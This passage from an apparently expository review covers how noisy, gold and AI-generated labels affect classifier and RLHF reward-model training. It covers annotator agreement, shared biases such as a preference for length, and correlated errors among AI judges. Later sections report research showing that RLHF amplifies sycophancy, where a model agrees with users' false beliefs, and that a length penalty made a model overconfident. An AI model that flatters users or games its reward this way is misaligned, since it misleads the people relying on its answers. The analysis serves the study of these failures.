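Difficulty-driven noise changes which examples are most worth relabelling. In the texture example with α0 = 5.3, compared with a first opinion on a randomly chosen new lesion, a second opinion on a lesion at the boundary adds about 1.6 times as much information about the boundary's position, and a first opinion on a new lesion at the boundary adds 2.2 times as much. Relabelling borderline lesions is therefore sensible when new borderline ones are scarce, and it introduces no bias if the analyst chooses them by their features and keeps all the labels.

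Choosing which examples to relabel because their labels look wrong is riskier. Independent readers call a lesion with τ = 0.9 benign 10% of the time, and the classifier needs those answers to learn that τ is 0.9. If a project sends only the benign answers for two more opinions and keeps the majority, just 1.9% of such lesions remain labeled benign. The classifier then learns a probability of 98% instead of 90%. The same procedure would help if the benign answers were accidental errors.

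A project can also decide as it goes how many labels an example needs. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) describes a method that uses estimates of each labeller's accuracy to judge how certain a label already is. In simulations limited to 15,000 labels, the method covered about 23% to 50% more examples, depending on the setting.

### Labels written by machines

Language models can now write both examples and labels, which makes large training sets cheap, but it is unclear how much their mistakes harm training. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, measured this for a small model that chooses between named options, such as which department should handle a customer's message. A language model wrote 2,818 training messages with their answers, and Khan and Misri replaced some of the answers with wrong ones. They then used a curve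 of accuracy against training set size for the uncorrupted data to find how many uncorrupted examples would have given the same accuracy.

| Training examples | Wrong answers | Accuracy | Equivalent clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,818 | None | 86.9% | 2,818 |
| 2,818 | 20%, at random | 83.5% | 1,098 |
| 1,413 | 20%, at random | 79.7% | 481 |
| 2,818 | 20%, the most confusable option | 79.4% | 455 |

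With random errors, a noisily labeled example was worth 0.34 to 0.39 of a correctly labeled one, close to the 0.36 that theory gives for two classes on the boundary. The agreement may be partly luck, since this task has up to twelve options and each noisy result comes from a single training run. At that rate, if the messages were free, it would be worth paying up to 2.6 to 2.9 times as much for a correct label as for a noisy one.

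Errors towards the most confusable option were far more harmful, with each example worth only 0.16 of a clean one. Such errors are consistent, so they resemble a real pattern. Khan and Misri had a second language model answer the test questions. It disagreed with the original answers 3.5% of the time, and in about half of its disagreements on multiple-choice questions it chose the most confusable option. Budgeting as if errors were random could therefore overestimate the value of machine labels. The study used no human labels, so it doesn't show how either rate compares with that of human annotators.

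### Mixing gold labels with cheap ones

A project can split its budget between weak and gold labels. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, priced a gold label at $1 and a weak label at $0.10 and looked for the best combination. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model to answer yes-or-no questions about texts, first on weak labels from a half-billion-parameter language model and then on gold labels.

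The best labels to buy depended on the budget. Up to $64, buying only weak labels worked best, because the money paid for too few gold labels to train the model. Between $256 and $512, a mixture of weak and gold labels was best, and from $1,024 up, gold labels alone were best. A separate average over three tasks shows the same pattern.

| Budget | Best accuracy | Weak labels as a share of all labels |
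|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

With a budget of $257, making 90% of the labels weak means buying roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 gold ones, so about half the money goes to each. At $1,025, only about $40 goes to weak labels.

The texture example shows why a mixture can beat either kind alone. Take the clinicians described earlier who lean towards malignancy, whose opinions leave an excess error of 0.75 percentage points however many the project buys. Now suppose that there are ten features instead of one, nine of them useless. With 100 biopsies alone, the large-sample formula gives an excess error of about 2.7 points, because the classifier has ten slopes to estimate. But the clinicians' bias affects only the intercept, so their opinions can supply the slopes while the 100 biopsies correct the intercept.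 The excess error then falls to about 0.27 points. (These figures are again a calculation, not a result from Mallen and Belrose.)

As the budget for ground-truth labels grows, the weak labels add less. Mallen and Belrose's procedure also trains on the two kinds of label in sequence and doesn't explicitly model the weak labels' errors, so it may not get the full benefit of combining them.

Accuracy can also depend on choices other than how the budget is divided. Showing the model two labelled examples along with each question raised accuracy from 70% to 75% at a budget of $65. At $257, buying gold labels for the questions the model was least certain about raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, though this gain is close to the variation between runs. Larger models needed fewer gold labels. With 256 to 1,024 gold labels, a 70-billion-parameter model showed most of its subject knowledge on an academic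 test, while the 8-billion-parameter model did not do so reliably.

The price of $0.10 per weak label leaves out the cost of training the small model that produces the labels. Mallen and Belrose trained it on 8,000 gold-labelled examples, which would cost $8,000 at their price of $1 each. The comparison therefore suits a project that already has a source of cheap labels or can spread the cost of building one over many tasks. Mallen and Belrose also used small language models to imitate unreliable supervision, and human annotators may make different mistakes.

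### Labels for testing a classifier

The best way to spend a labeling budget can differ between training and test sets. Dorner and Hardt study how to label a test set used to pick the more accurate of two finished classifiers. They prove that with a large enough budget, one noisy label per test example gives the best chance of picking correctly. A search over nearly five billion combinations of smaller budgets and accuracies found no exception.

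Suppose annotators are right 80% of the time. Their errors shrink the expected difference between the two classifiers' measured accuracies to 60% of its true size. A majority of three annotators is right 89.6% of the time, which keeps the expected difference at 79% of its true size, 1.32 times as large as with single labels. But using the same number of labels on three times as many examples reduces the random scatter by a factor of √3, or 1.73. Taking a majority of three never increases the expected difference by more than a factor of 1.5, so labeling more examples is better however accurate the annotators are.

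The result assumes that most annotators would label each example correctly, which rules out misconceptions that most of them share. It can also fail if unlabelled examples are expensive, if the label errors favour the worse classifier, or if voting corrects labels mainly where that helps the better one. It applies to comparing existing classifiers and does not settle how to train them.

A related result limits how many gold labels an AI judge can replace in testing. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, study methods that collect many cheap scores from a judge and use a few gold labels to correct the judge's bias. If r is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones, these methods need at least 1 − r² times as many gold labels as testing without the judge, even with unlimited judge scores. They prove that when the judge is no more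 accurate than the model under test, r² is at most one half for right-or-wrong scores, so the judge can save at most half of the gold labels.

The experiments usually showed smaller savings, and savings exceeded half only when the strongest models of the time judged much weaker ones. The limit applies equally to crowd workers who stand in for experts, but again only when their labels are used to measure a model's performance. A classifier trained on noisy labels can be more accurate than the annotators who gave them.

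Gold labels bought for one test can also make later tests cheaper. *HERO* (Ruan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses gold labels from earlier rounds of testing to estimate how often each cheap annotator misses a positive case or wrongly reports one, then corrects new scores from the same annotators without buying more gold labels. In the paper's data, agreement with the gold labels ranged from below 40% to above 80% across seven such annotators. The correction assumes that each annotator's error rates stay the same from one task to the next, which would fail if the new task contained more hard cases.

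## Human feedback used to train AI systems

Developers train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which an annotator reads a prompt and two answers from a language model and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the language model to write answers that score highly. Each choice is a noisy label, and the reward model is in effect a classifier that predicts which of two answers a person would pick.

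### A comparison as a logistic regression example

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write it as

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)])),

where r is the reward. A language model turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, φ, and the simplest reward is a weighted sum of them, r = β′φ. If d stands for the difference φ(A) − φ(B), the formula becomes

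τ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β′d)).

This is logistic regression, with the difference between the two answers' features as the input and "A is better" as the positive class. It has no intercept, because swapping the two answers must reverse the prediction. Adding ten points to every answer's reward doesn't change any prediction, so comparisons can show only differences in reward, not whether two answers are both good or both bad.

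The efficiency formula therefore has the same form for human feedback. If several people judge the same pair of answers and their votes average τ, the formula gives how many gold labels those votes are worth, as it does for clinicians judging a lesion.

Close calls are less useful here than they were for placing a boundary between benign and malignant lesions. With a single feature, two answers of nearly equal quality also have nearly equal features, so d is close to zero and the choice reveals little about β. Fisher information is highest for a comparison that about 92% of people would decide the same way, which carries eleven times as much information as a 60–40 comparison. With many features, a close call can still be informative if the answers differ in several ways, for example if one is accurate but dull and the other lively but vague, because the choice shows how people trade one quality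 against another.

### Where the theory strains

The efficiency formula assumes far more examples than coefficients, and features that stay fixed. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for a language model with seven billion parameters. Developers also usually adjust the features while training the reward model. A comparison on a new prompt can improve the features in a way that another opinion on an old prompt probably can't, so the formula may understate the value of new prompts.

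Comparisons are also not independent. An annotator who ranks four answers produces six comparisons, and misjudging one answer can spoil three of them. An annotator's tastes also affect judgments across prompts. *Cheems* (2025), a guide to building Chinese reward models, describes a team of 29 annotators who each judged about 40 sets of three answers a day. If one of them dislikes bullet points, this will affect hundreds of sets within a month. α0 does not capture this dependence between examples, just as it does not capture the dependence created by clinicians who misjudge every lesion of a certain type.

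The largest departure comes after the reward model is finished. Developers train the language model to raise its reward, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. If λ is the strength of the penalty, the best attainable model gives each answer a probability proportional to

(original probability) × exp(r / λ).

The size of the reward now matters as well as how it ranks answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing the penalty by that constant. In the texture example, training on the majority votes of 25 annotators inflated the slope from 2 to 9.1. A reward model with the same inflation would cut the effective penalty to 22% of its intended strength unless the developers noticed and retuned it. Overconfidence therefore changes how far the language model moves,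 although it barely changed the classifier's error rate.

The trained language model then writes answers unlike those the annotators compared. Asymptotic relative efficiency measures excess error on examples from the same population as the training data, so it does not measure how well the reward model will score these new answers.

### What counts as the true label?

No test settles which of two answers is better as simply as a biopsy settles whether a lesion is malignant. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider, give evidence about some fact, or exercise authority as representatives of the population. The fact may be about the world, such as a correct drug dose, or about a community, such as what its members find offensive.

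| Role of annotators | Ground truth | Meaning of a 3–2 split | Limit on adding annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | The designers' own verdict | At least two misread the designers | One designer verdict, if errors are slips |
| Evidence about the world | The fact itself | At least two are wrong | One verified answer, if errors are slips |
| Evidence about a community | The share who prefer each answer | A rough estimate of that share | How well the pool represents the community |
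| Authority | The decision of a representative group | A decision with a minority | How well the group represents the public |

(The first three columns follow Coyne's argument. The last applies the theory from earlier sections.)

InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, is Coyne's main example of extension. Its developers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants for annotation work who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Under this reading, an annotator who disagrees with the developers is wrong. If the guidelines settle every case and annotators depart from them only by mistake, their labels are noisy copies of the developers' verdicts, and any number of labels on one comparison give at most as much information as one such verdict. An annotator at the 75% threshold, with errors spread uniformly, would supply a quarter of a verdict's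 information on a close call. If the guidelines leave close calls open, the errors depend on the answers themselves and the limit no longer holds.

*Cheems* takes a similar approach. Two annotators work independently and must reach 90% agreement. They settle differences using the guidelines rather than personal judgement, and difficult cases can go as far as the algorithm's developers.

For facts about the world, the limit depends on how annotators work. An annotator who looks up a drug dose usually gives the true label, with occasional errors, while one who judges by how plausible the answer sounds is responding to its features. Labels from many annotators of the second kind could in principle be more informative than one verified answer. But false answers can sound plausible to everybody, in which case the votes don't average to τ.

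The community reading fits the independent-reading account best. If the target is the share of people who prefer answer A, a randomly chosen person's choice is a fair draw from that share, and nobody in the panel is wrong. Random selection then guarantees the assumption, which nothing guaranteed for clinicians. Coyne concludes that a percentage suits this purpose better than a majority vote, and that developers shouldn't use agreement between annotators to check quality. A rule like the 90% requirement in *Cheems* would remove the differences that developers were trying to measure.

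Under the authority reading, the vote itself makes an answer the right one. Coyne suggests majority rule as a natural starting point, though whether to keep the vote percentages is then a question of fairness, not statistics. A small panel can still misrepresent the public. If 60% of the public prefers one of two answers, the majority of a random panel of five will choose the other answer 32% of the time.

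Real projects often mix these roles. In its 2022 work on helpful and harmless assistants, Anthropic let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, but its researchers also discussed hard cases with them in a shared chat channel. Coyne classes the first practice as evidence. He recommends separate procedures for separate qualities. For example, designers might decide the tone of the answers, experts might judge their factual accuracy, and a representative group might decide how to handle political controversy.

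### How often people agree

In several recent projects, two people choosing between answers agree about 80% of the time. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement on 300 prompts. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) reports around 80% from a double-blind check of 5% of its 1,331 pairs of legal answers, or fewer than 70 pairs.

Part of the remaining disagreement comes from unclear questions. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) paid experts $250 an hour and collected three judgements per example. Better instructions raised the share of unanimous judgements of an answer's correctness from 61% to 75%, which is equivalent to raising agreement between two annotators from 74% to 83%.

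People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of them. The rate was 73.9% when they had first rated one answer much better and 58.6% when they had rated it slightly better, though with so few comparisons the gap could be chance. Someone who picks their usual favourite 80% of the time would repeat 68% of their choices. As with agreement between annotators, the rate alone doesn't distinguish careless slips from near-ties. The researchers then tested models only on the strong preferences, so their test leaves out many close calls.

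Measuring disagreement between annotators requires several labels per comparison, which few data sets have. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses one data set with three to five annotators per answer and converts their judgements into shares. It had to drop comparisons with only one label.

### When the choice of annotators changes the verdict

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some annotators' answers don't reflect any preference. In PRISM, a data set of ratings of chatbot answers, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, one person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0. Across pairs of PluriHarms prompts with the same meaning, 16.7% of the paired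 ratings differed by more than 30 points.

A larger panel would average out such inconsistency if it were random, but the more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew panels of five and took the majority view on whether each prompt scored above 50. Panels of consistent annotators reversed the verdict of panels drawn from all annotators on 17 prompts, and panels of inconsistent annotators did so on 11.

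The two groups have different average votes, so choosing between them changes what the reward model learns, not just how precisely it learns. The experiment can't show which group is right. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a person may consistently apply a mistaken standard, and they leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

### Estimates of noise in public data

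Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimated the share of wrong labels in five public data sets. They used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that conflict with a trained model's predictions. The last column below shows how much of a gold label's information each label would keep on the boundary if the flagged share were a uniform flip rate. (That column is a calculation from the formula (1 − 2ε)², not part of the study.)

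| Data set | Annotators | Flagged as possible errors | Information kept under uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% | 94% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% | 86% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% | 77% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% | 5% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% | 0.2% |

A literal reading of the bottom two rows, which makes the data nearly worthless, may understate its value, because a label can conflict with a model's prediction and still be correct. In the texture example, a perfect model would conflict with 15.9% of the biopsy results, all of which are correct. A model that has missed an important feature will conflict with even more.

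The form of the data may also inflate the figures. Pan and colleagues train reward models on single answers instead of pairs. If Cleanlab also judged single answers, a good answer that lost to an even better one would be labelled bad and look like an error. Low figures are equally hard to interpret, because an AI annotator that always favours the same style is easy to predict, and its labels will rarely be flagged whether or not that style is better. The percentages measure how well a particular model can predict the labels, which depends on more than how many labels are wrong.

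### What happens to minority views

Work on hate speech shows how a majority vote can hide minority views. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) used HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 posts, each labelled by three people as hateful, offensive or normal. The annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. When two annotators disagreed over whether a post was hateful or offensive, they had often highlighted much the same words as their reason, so they had probably noticed the same things but drawn the line between the two labels in different places.

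On the disputed test posts, a trained classifier matched the majority label about 70% of the time. Training on soft labels barely changed this figure or the accuracy, though it made the classifier less confident when it was wrong. Accuracy here meant agreement with the majority, so a prediction that matched the minority label counted as a mistake.

A forced choice can also hide agreement. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to accept or reject each of three answers to locally relevant prompts, with three people per prompt. They give the example of the country's independence, which could be dated to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. On 85 of 107 prompts (79%), at least two answers had majority support, so choosing only one would discard an answer that most of the people who judged that prompt accepted.

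The percentage is less striking given that participants accepted 65% of all answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-supported answers. The percentage therefore shows that people often accept several answers, but not that each answer represents a distinct point of view. A Bradley–Terry model would at least give the runner-up a score, but it could not record that both answers were acceptable, because it learns only the difference between their scores.

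Chua and colleagues cite *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values* (Ali et al., 2026), which found that annotators' demographics and the way a project handles disagreement can change how the trained model behaves.

### A bias that everyone shares

Suppose all annotators slightly favour longer answers, regardless of quality. If ℓ is the difference in length between two answers and γ is the size of the shared bias, the log-odds of choosing A become β′d + γℓ. These choices fit a Bradley–Terry model perfectly, but with γ added to the coefficient for length, so the reward model converges on the wrong coefficient. As with the clinicians who leaned towards malignancy, collecting more labels doesn't remove the bias, and neither ρ nor calibration against fresh choices from the same people reveals it.

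A limited number of gold labels can beat an unlimited number of biased ones. (The derivation and figures here are a calculation, not a result from the papers cited.) Let v be the variance that one gold-labelled example gives the estimated coefficient, so that n examples give a variance of v/n. The mean squared errors are then

- gold labels: v/n
- biased labels: γ² plus a variance that shrinks as labels accumulate

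The second can never fall below γ². Gold labels win against any number of biased ones as soon as v/n is smaller than γ², which means

n > v / γ².

We can estimate v roughly by measuring length in standard deviations and ignoring the other features. If τ(1 − τ) averages 0.2 and the lengths of the two answers in each pair are independent, v is about 2.5.

| Chance of choosing the longer of two equally good answers (one standard deviation longer) | Bias γ | Gold labels that beat any number of biased ones |
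|---|---|---|
| 51.2% | 0.05 | 1,000 |
| 52.5% | 0.10 | 250 |
| 55.0% | 0.20 | 63 |

A bias half as large takes four times as many gold labels to correct, so a very small bias may not be worth correcting. The table covers only the length coefficient. Sixty-three comparisons could not estimate thousands of other coefficients, so a project would do better to learn those from cheap labels and use its gold labels to correct the length coefficient. This requires someone to suspect that the length coefficient is biased.

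Whether γ is an error depends on the ground truth. If designers want concise answers and annotators like long ones, γ is a bias under the extension reading. If the aim is to learn what the public prefers and the public likes long answers, γ belongs in the reward. But it is a bias if the annotators like length more than the public does, for example because they skim.

### Why optimisation enlarges the error

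An annotator with γ = 0.2 picks the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time, and training a language model against the resulting reward magnifies this slight preference. If the original answers' lengths follow a bell curve and are unrelated to quality, the formula for the best attainable model gives an increase in average length of γ/λ standard deviations. With λ = 0.1, the calculated increase is two standard deviations, so the average answer would be longer than about 98% of the original ones. The same factor of 1/λ magnifies real improvements in quality, so the answers may still be better overall.

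*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the same mechanism for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. The paper assumes unlimited comparisons, which removes random error but leaves the bias. Under weak optimisation, sycophancy grows if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, this happens exactly when the average log-odds of preferring agreement over correction are positive.

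That average can differ from what annotators prefer in most comparisons. Suppose annotators prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but reject it 99% of the time in the tenth, where agreeing is dangerous. The log-odds of preferring agreement are 0.41 in each of the nine pairs and −4.6 in the tenth, so they average about −0.1. The reward is then slightly higher for correction, though annotators favour agreement in most pairs.

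Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor answers that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions in which the user hints at a wrong answer, generated 64 answers to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then had a language model write several answers per prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the rest.

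Optimisation makes the language model follow the reward more closely, whether or not the reward is accurate. The experiment doesn't trace the reward models' preference to particular annotators, and some of that preference may arise because the reward models can't distinguish true answers from false ones.

Penalizing a known bias in the reward can make a language model worse in other ways. Lamparth and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter language model with a reward that deducted points for length. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but it also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the deduction, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. Lamparth and colleagues explain that the reward model gives higher scores for several superficial features, so when one is penalized, training strengthens another. They prove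 that no test on a fixed set of answers can distinguish this shift from a successful correction, so developers also have to examine the answers the language model writes after training. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with the evidence needed to confirm success.

### AI systems as raters

Developers increasingly use language models instead of people to make these comparisons, which costs far less. Coyne cites early studies in which AI feedback performed about as well as human feedback on benchmarks, or better. In *TaP*, different AI annotators agreed with each other over 90% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for people. This higher agreement is reassuring only if the AI annotators' mistakes are independent.

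Asking one model the same question repeatedly adds very little information. With its randomness switched off, the model usually gives the same answer each time, so ρ is close to one. With randomness switched on, repeated answers give a more precise estimate of the model's own probability of preferring A, but they don't measure how far that probability is from τ. Asking different models helps more, but less than collecting the same number of independent labels would.

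Two studies from 2026 measured the correlation between different models' errors. Both used the survey formula for effective sample size, where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. The final column shows 1/ρ, the upper limit on the effective sample size for a panel of any size with that correlation.

| Panel | Error correlation | Effective number of judges | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
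| Ten judges: five small open models, two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Three leading models from different companies | 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Ten human labels | 0.08 to 0.16 | 4.0 to 5.8 | 6 to 12 |

The first and third rows come from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. The three leading models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) chose the better answer about 92% of the time on pairs with known winners, but they made the same mistakes far more often than chance would predict. Leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as Google's models shared with one another. Two copies of a small model that differed only in their random training seed had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

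The second and fourth rows come from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which used the sentence pairs described earlier, each with 100 human labels. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, and its best single member was right on 71.8%. Shared difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

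The comparison with people flatters the people. Kohli drew the ten human labels at random from the pooled votes on each pair, and "correct" meant the majority answer of the same 100 people. If most people misread a sentence, their misreading counted as the truth. (The human correlations and limits in the table are worked back from Kohli's effective numbers.)

The effective number of judges also can't be read as a number of gold labels, because a weak judge's vote may be worth much less than one gold label. Hossain and colleagues raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8 by adding five small open models to six leading ones. But the majority vote of all 11 models was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

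For a project that combines people and AI, the correlation between human and AI errors matters most, and neither agreement rates nor Kohli's design can measure it. In *LegalRewardBench*, people agreed with the automatic annotation about 80% of the time, roughly as often as with each other, but the same would be true if both people and the annotation favored confident prose. Shapira and colleagues see feedback from models or explicit rules as a way to avoid inheriting annotators' biases. That should work for biases the models don't have. But a model trained on human comparisons may well have learned the annotators' preference for longer answers or answers that agree with them, in which case adding it to the panel would not change γ.

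### The case for cheap feedback in bulk

The record of RLHF is evidence against all this. Liu and colleagues credit it with a central role in landmark models such as InstructGPT, whose developers relied on ordinary paid annotators. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers prioritized variety over careful checking, hoping that with the wisdom of the crowd their data would be about as useful as a smaller, more thoroughly validated set. Ghafouri and colleagues raise the same objection to their own argument, that inconsistencies average out at scale and existing methods are good enough. They reply that systematic inconsistencies may not average out, but concede that the effect on finished models remains an open question.

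Much of the theory supports optimism about noisy human labels. More comparisons can make up for random errors, and independent labelers who err on close calls do no harm. Even a biased reward can help on most prompts, as it did in the sycophancy experiment, where correction scored higher on 60–70% of them.

The way developers evaluate language models can hide a bias that annotators share. Liu and colleagues note that pairwise comparisons are used to train language models and also to evaluate them, for instance on public sites where visitors choose between two models' answers. If the people who compare the finished models share the annotators' taste for long or agreeable answers, a model that has learned this taste will win. Developers would then mistake the bias for an improvement, whereas random noise in the training labels would show up as a weaker model.

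For mathematics and programming, developers can now often avoid the problem by rewarding answers that pass a proof checker or software tests, which act as gold labels and cost very little per answer. No such checks exist for tone, tact or most questions of harm, so estimating γ there still requires someone to decide what the right answer is and to pay for enough careful judgements to compare with the cheap ones.
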